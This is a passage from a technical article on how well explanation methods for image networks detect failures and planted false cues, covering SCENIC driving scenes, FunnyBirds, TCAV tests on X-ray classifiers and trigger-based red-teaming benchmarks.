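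| Situation | Failures, original program | Failures, best rule | Failures, other three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | 67.4–73.0% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | 35.7–42.2% |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | 36.5–50.6% |
| Car suddenly changing lane | 10.4% | 57.3% | 9.9–37.5% |

New scenes are better evidence than another set of photographs. By default, SCENIC chooses a car's model independently of the weather, so a car model can't be linked to failures just because it appears mostly in the rain. With 500 images, the margin of error for the best rules is only three to four points. Two of the 16 rules did slightly worse than the original program, so the check can reject a rule.

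A rule can have a high failure rate and still cover few of the failures. The best traffic-island rule requires the car to be one particular model out of 14 and within 8.84 m. At most 7% of the scenes can satisfy it, so it covers at most about 18% of the failures. The best lane-change rule specifies the models of three cars and narrow ranges for three colour values. If the program draws all of these uniformly and independently, about one scene in 180,000 satisfies the rule. Kim and colleagues report that this rule covers 87.1% of the original feature space, but that figure can't be its share of the scenes.

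The game also added things that the program had not specified. In the junction scenes, pedestrians appeared close to the camera, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. The rules could not include the pedestrians because the game provided no data about them.

The team also used on/off patterns of SqueezeDet's neurons to help find the rules. This gave the most precise rule for correct detections in all four situations, but the best failure rule in only one. The final rules still describe when the detector fails, not which concepts it uses.

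In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used SCENIC and the X-Plane simulator to find conditions in which an experimental Boeing taxiing system strayed from the centre line. They confirmed the causes with specialised tests and also retrained the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure.

### Birds with removable parts

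An experimenter knows what is in a generated scene, but not which parts of it matter to the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured how much parts matter by removing them. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings for a cartoon bird, which gives 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 at random as the classes. They trained the networks on 50,000 images, after removing a random number of parts from half of them. Removing a beak in a test therefore did not produce an unfamiliar kind of image, as pasting a square over part of a photograph does.

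For each of the 500 test images, the team removed one part at a time and recorded how far the score of the correct class fell. They then compared the resulting ranking of the five parts with the ranking given by the explanation. If d is the difference between a part's two ranks, the rank correlation for five parts is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

correctness = ½ + ½ × (average ρ)

An explanation that swaps the two most important parts and reverses the order of the other three has Σd² = 10, so ρ = 0.5 and its correctness is 0.75. Random rankings score about 0.5.

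The team tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. Besides correctness, they measured completeness and contrastivity. Completeness is high if the parts an explanation marks as important are enough for the prediction and the explanation leaves out the unimportant parts. Contrastivity is high if the explanations for two classes each point to the parts that belong to that class.

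| Network and explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| BagNet, built-in explanation | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet, built-in explanation | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Grad-CAM is the forerunner of the technique behind the TaxiNet heatmaps, and its correctness varies from 0.75 to 0.55 with the network. A convincing heatmap in one network is therefore weak evidence that the method will work in another. Even the highest correctness of all, 0.79, allows about as many ranking errors as in the example above. (The published table also gives a method called LIME a correctness of 0, but only because LIME doesn't rank parts.)

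ProtoPNet's explanations are closest to the concepts in the earlier studies. ProtoPNet justifies a prediction by showing that a patch of the image looks like a patch of a training image. Its correctness of 0.24 means that its ranking tends to be the reverse of the measured one. Of 1,000 patches that Hesse and colleagues examined, only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the matching training patch, and 26.3% of the test patches didn't overlap any bird part.

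Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measured ranking is a simplification because it treats each part separately. With 50 random classes, the tail, wings and beak together are enough to identify about four birds in five, so other parts can often make up for a missing one, much as backup neurons do.

Later work has kept the design. *SIC* (2025) introduced a classifier with built-in explanations, which scored 0.97 for completeness but only 0.72 for correctness, slightly below BagNet. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to medicine, using drawings of lung nodules whose roundness, size, edge and other attributes can be set separately. A formula combines these attributes into a class from 1 to 5. An oval nodule gains two points and a round one loses two, unless the nodule has internal structure, which reverses the effect.

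Five models trained on 1,800 drawings placed 95 to 100% of test nodules within one class of the right answer. But when Gallée and colleagues varied roundness alone, the models followed the rule that generated the labels only for nodules without internal structure. Even a very accurate network may therefore have learned a different rule from the one used to label its training data.

### A planted false cue

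Adebayo and colleagues made sure that their networks depended on the cue before testing any explanations. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. Then they took images that the network did not assign to this class, added the cue and measured

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the class

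A network counted as defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The score comes from an intervention, so it supports the claim that a network uses a cue.

For the X-rays, the researchers learned concept vectors for the planted cues and for six regions of the hand that a radiologist would examine. They learned each vector 100 times and calculated TCAV scores, which measure how often a concept raises the score of a class. Tests with these vectors detected the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but missed their reliance on the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

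They then compared only the scores for the six hand regions, since an engineer who hadn't thought of a tag would have only those to compare. A statistical test showed no difference between the normal and defective networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but an engineer would have had no warning of the defect. TCAV did not, however, wrongly indicate that the normal networks used the cues.

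The ratings from the user study in the first section show how much this matters in practice. The table gives the median ratings for the warned and unwarned groups on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal, unwarned | Defective, unwarned | Normal, warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
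| Concept vectors (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and concept vectors lowered the defective classifier's median rating by one point, only to the middle of the scale. With a warning, concept vectors lowered it to 2, the only median low enough to count as a rejection. Even then, the normal classifier scored only one point higher. Influential images, the training examples that most affected a prediction, led to no difference between the two classifiers' ratings.

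### Cues that nobody suspects

Checking for a suspected cue takes one concept vector and a comparison, but finding an unsuspected one requires a search, which is limited to what the method can represent. Adebayo and colleagues examined an automatic approach that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. This approach isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and its segmentation was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

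Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that people may overlook traces of a cue in an explanation. They planted one of three cues (a square, a stripe or noise) in two collections of simple shapes. For each cue, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from, using 70 networks of each kind for training and the other 30 for testing.

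The classifier was 72 to 100% accurate with heatmaps and 57 to 74% accurate with extracted concepts, compared with 50% for guessing. Extracted concepts did worst in five of the six comparisons. For one collection, heatmaps gave at least 98% accuracy even on images without the cue from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious sign of the fault in these heatmaps.

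This is good evidence for the information claim, but it does not show that anyone can find an unsuspected cue, because the classifier had already seen explanations from 70 networks with the same cue. A stricter test would train the classifier on squares and stripes and test it on noise.

Recent methods try to identify the cue automatically. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a network's activations into concept directions without using labels for the bias. It then looks for directions that a correction step strengthens when the network missed a class and weakens when it wrongly predicted that class. Suppressing these concepts substantially improved accuracy on the worst-affected group in two standard tests, one with birds on misleading backgrounds and one with faces. In audio, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five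 cues, and the networks learned four. The method clearly identified three of those four, described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms.

These results are more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, although they come from different methods and tasks. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) goes further by searching an ordinary ImageNet transformer with no planted cues, and gives examples for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird". An engineer can check each proposed cue with an intervention, but can't count the cues that the search missed. The audio study could count missed cues because its cues were planted.

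### Are planted cues too easy to find?

A tag that appears on every image of a class is a reliable signal, so a network may learn it more strongly than a natural cue that appears on only some of them. An explanation method could then find the tag easily but miss the kind of fault that matters in a hospital.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for part of this objection. The team planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each meant to make it predict a particular wrong class. Eight were inserted patches or changes of style, such as a smiley or a wood-grain texture, and these worked on 82 to 100% of the validation images. The other four were ordinary objects. To plant the fork, for example, the team took some training photographs that already contained forks and relabelled them as "cicada". These four triggers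 worked only 31 to 43% of the time, so the network depended on them much less consistently.

But many methods fail even when the cue is easy. Casper and colleagues tested 16 heatmap methods on images containing the planted patches, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating them. In the case of the blurred X-rays, the network learned the planted cue thoroughly, yet the explanation missed it. Failing such a test is therefore strong evidence against a method, while passing is only weak evidence that it will find natural cues. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) calls planted triggers a basic sanity check. It reports that crowdworkers had identified the triggers in the earlier benchmark 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But they chose from eight options, which is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering a fault.

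Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that a test using cartoon birds is useful as long as explanation methods still struggle with it. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which barely changed the results because the networks learned to ignore them. They recommend also testing on natural images.

Another criticism is that researchers who know how their data was made may still not know which features their network uses. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that correct explanations derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only when the network is handcrafted too, since equally accurate networks can use different features. Handcrafting the network makes the right answer certain, but a method that explains a handcrafted network may still fail on a trained one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also criticises answers defined independently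 of the network, and praises the interventions in FunnyBirds for staying close to the network's own decisions.

Newer benchmarks let researchers adjust the difficulty. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents one in which researchers choose the concepts and the label quality, so they can trace a failure to the model or to the data. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) uses images with 16 abstract patterns and six known rules, each involving eight of the patterns. A collection like this would suit Feature-Guided Analysis, because an engineer could compare the neuron rules with concept labels free of human error and rearrange the patterns to break any accidental link between them.

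The most direct way to test whether a failure found in simulated scenes also occurs in reality is to look for it in real data. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) describes an algorithm that searches a labelled collection for real scenes that match a SCENIC program, and *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) does the same for recordings over time. An engineer can then run the detector on the matches and see whether it fails there too. The search works only if the labels record the properties used in the rule. In nuImages, for example, the labels identify which objects are cars but not the model of each car, so they are not enough to check the full traffic-island rule.
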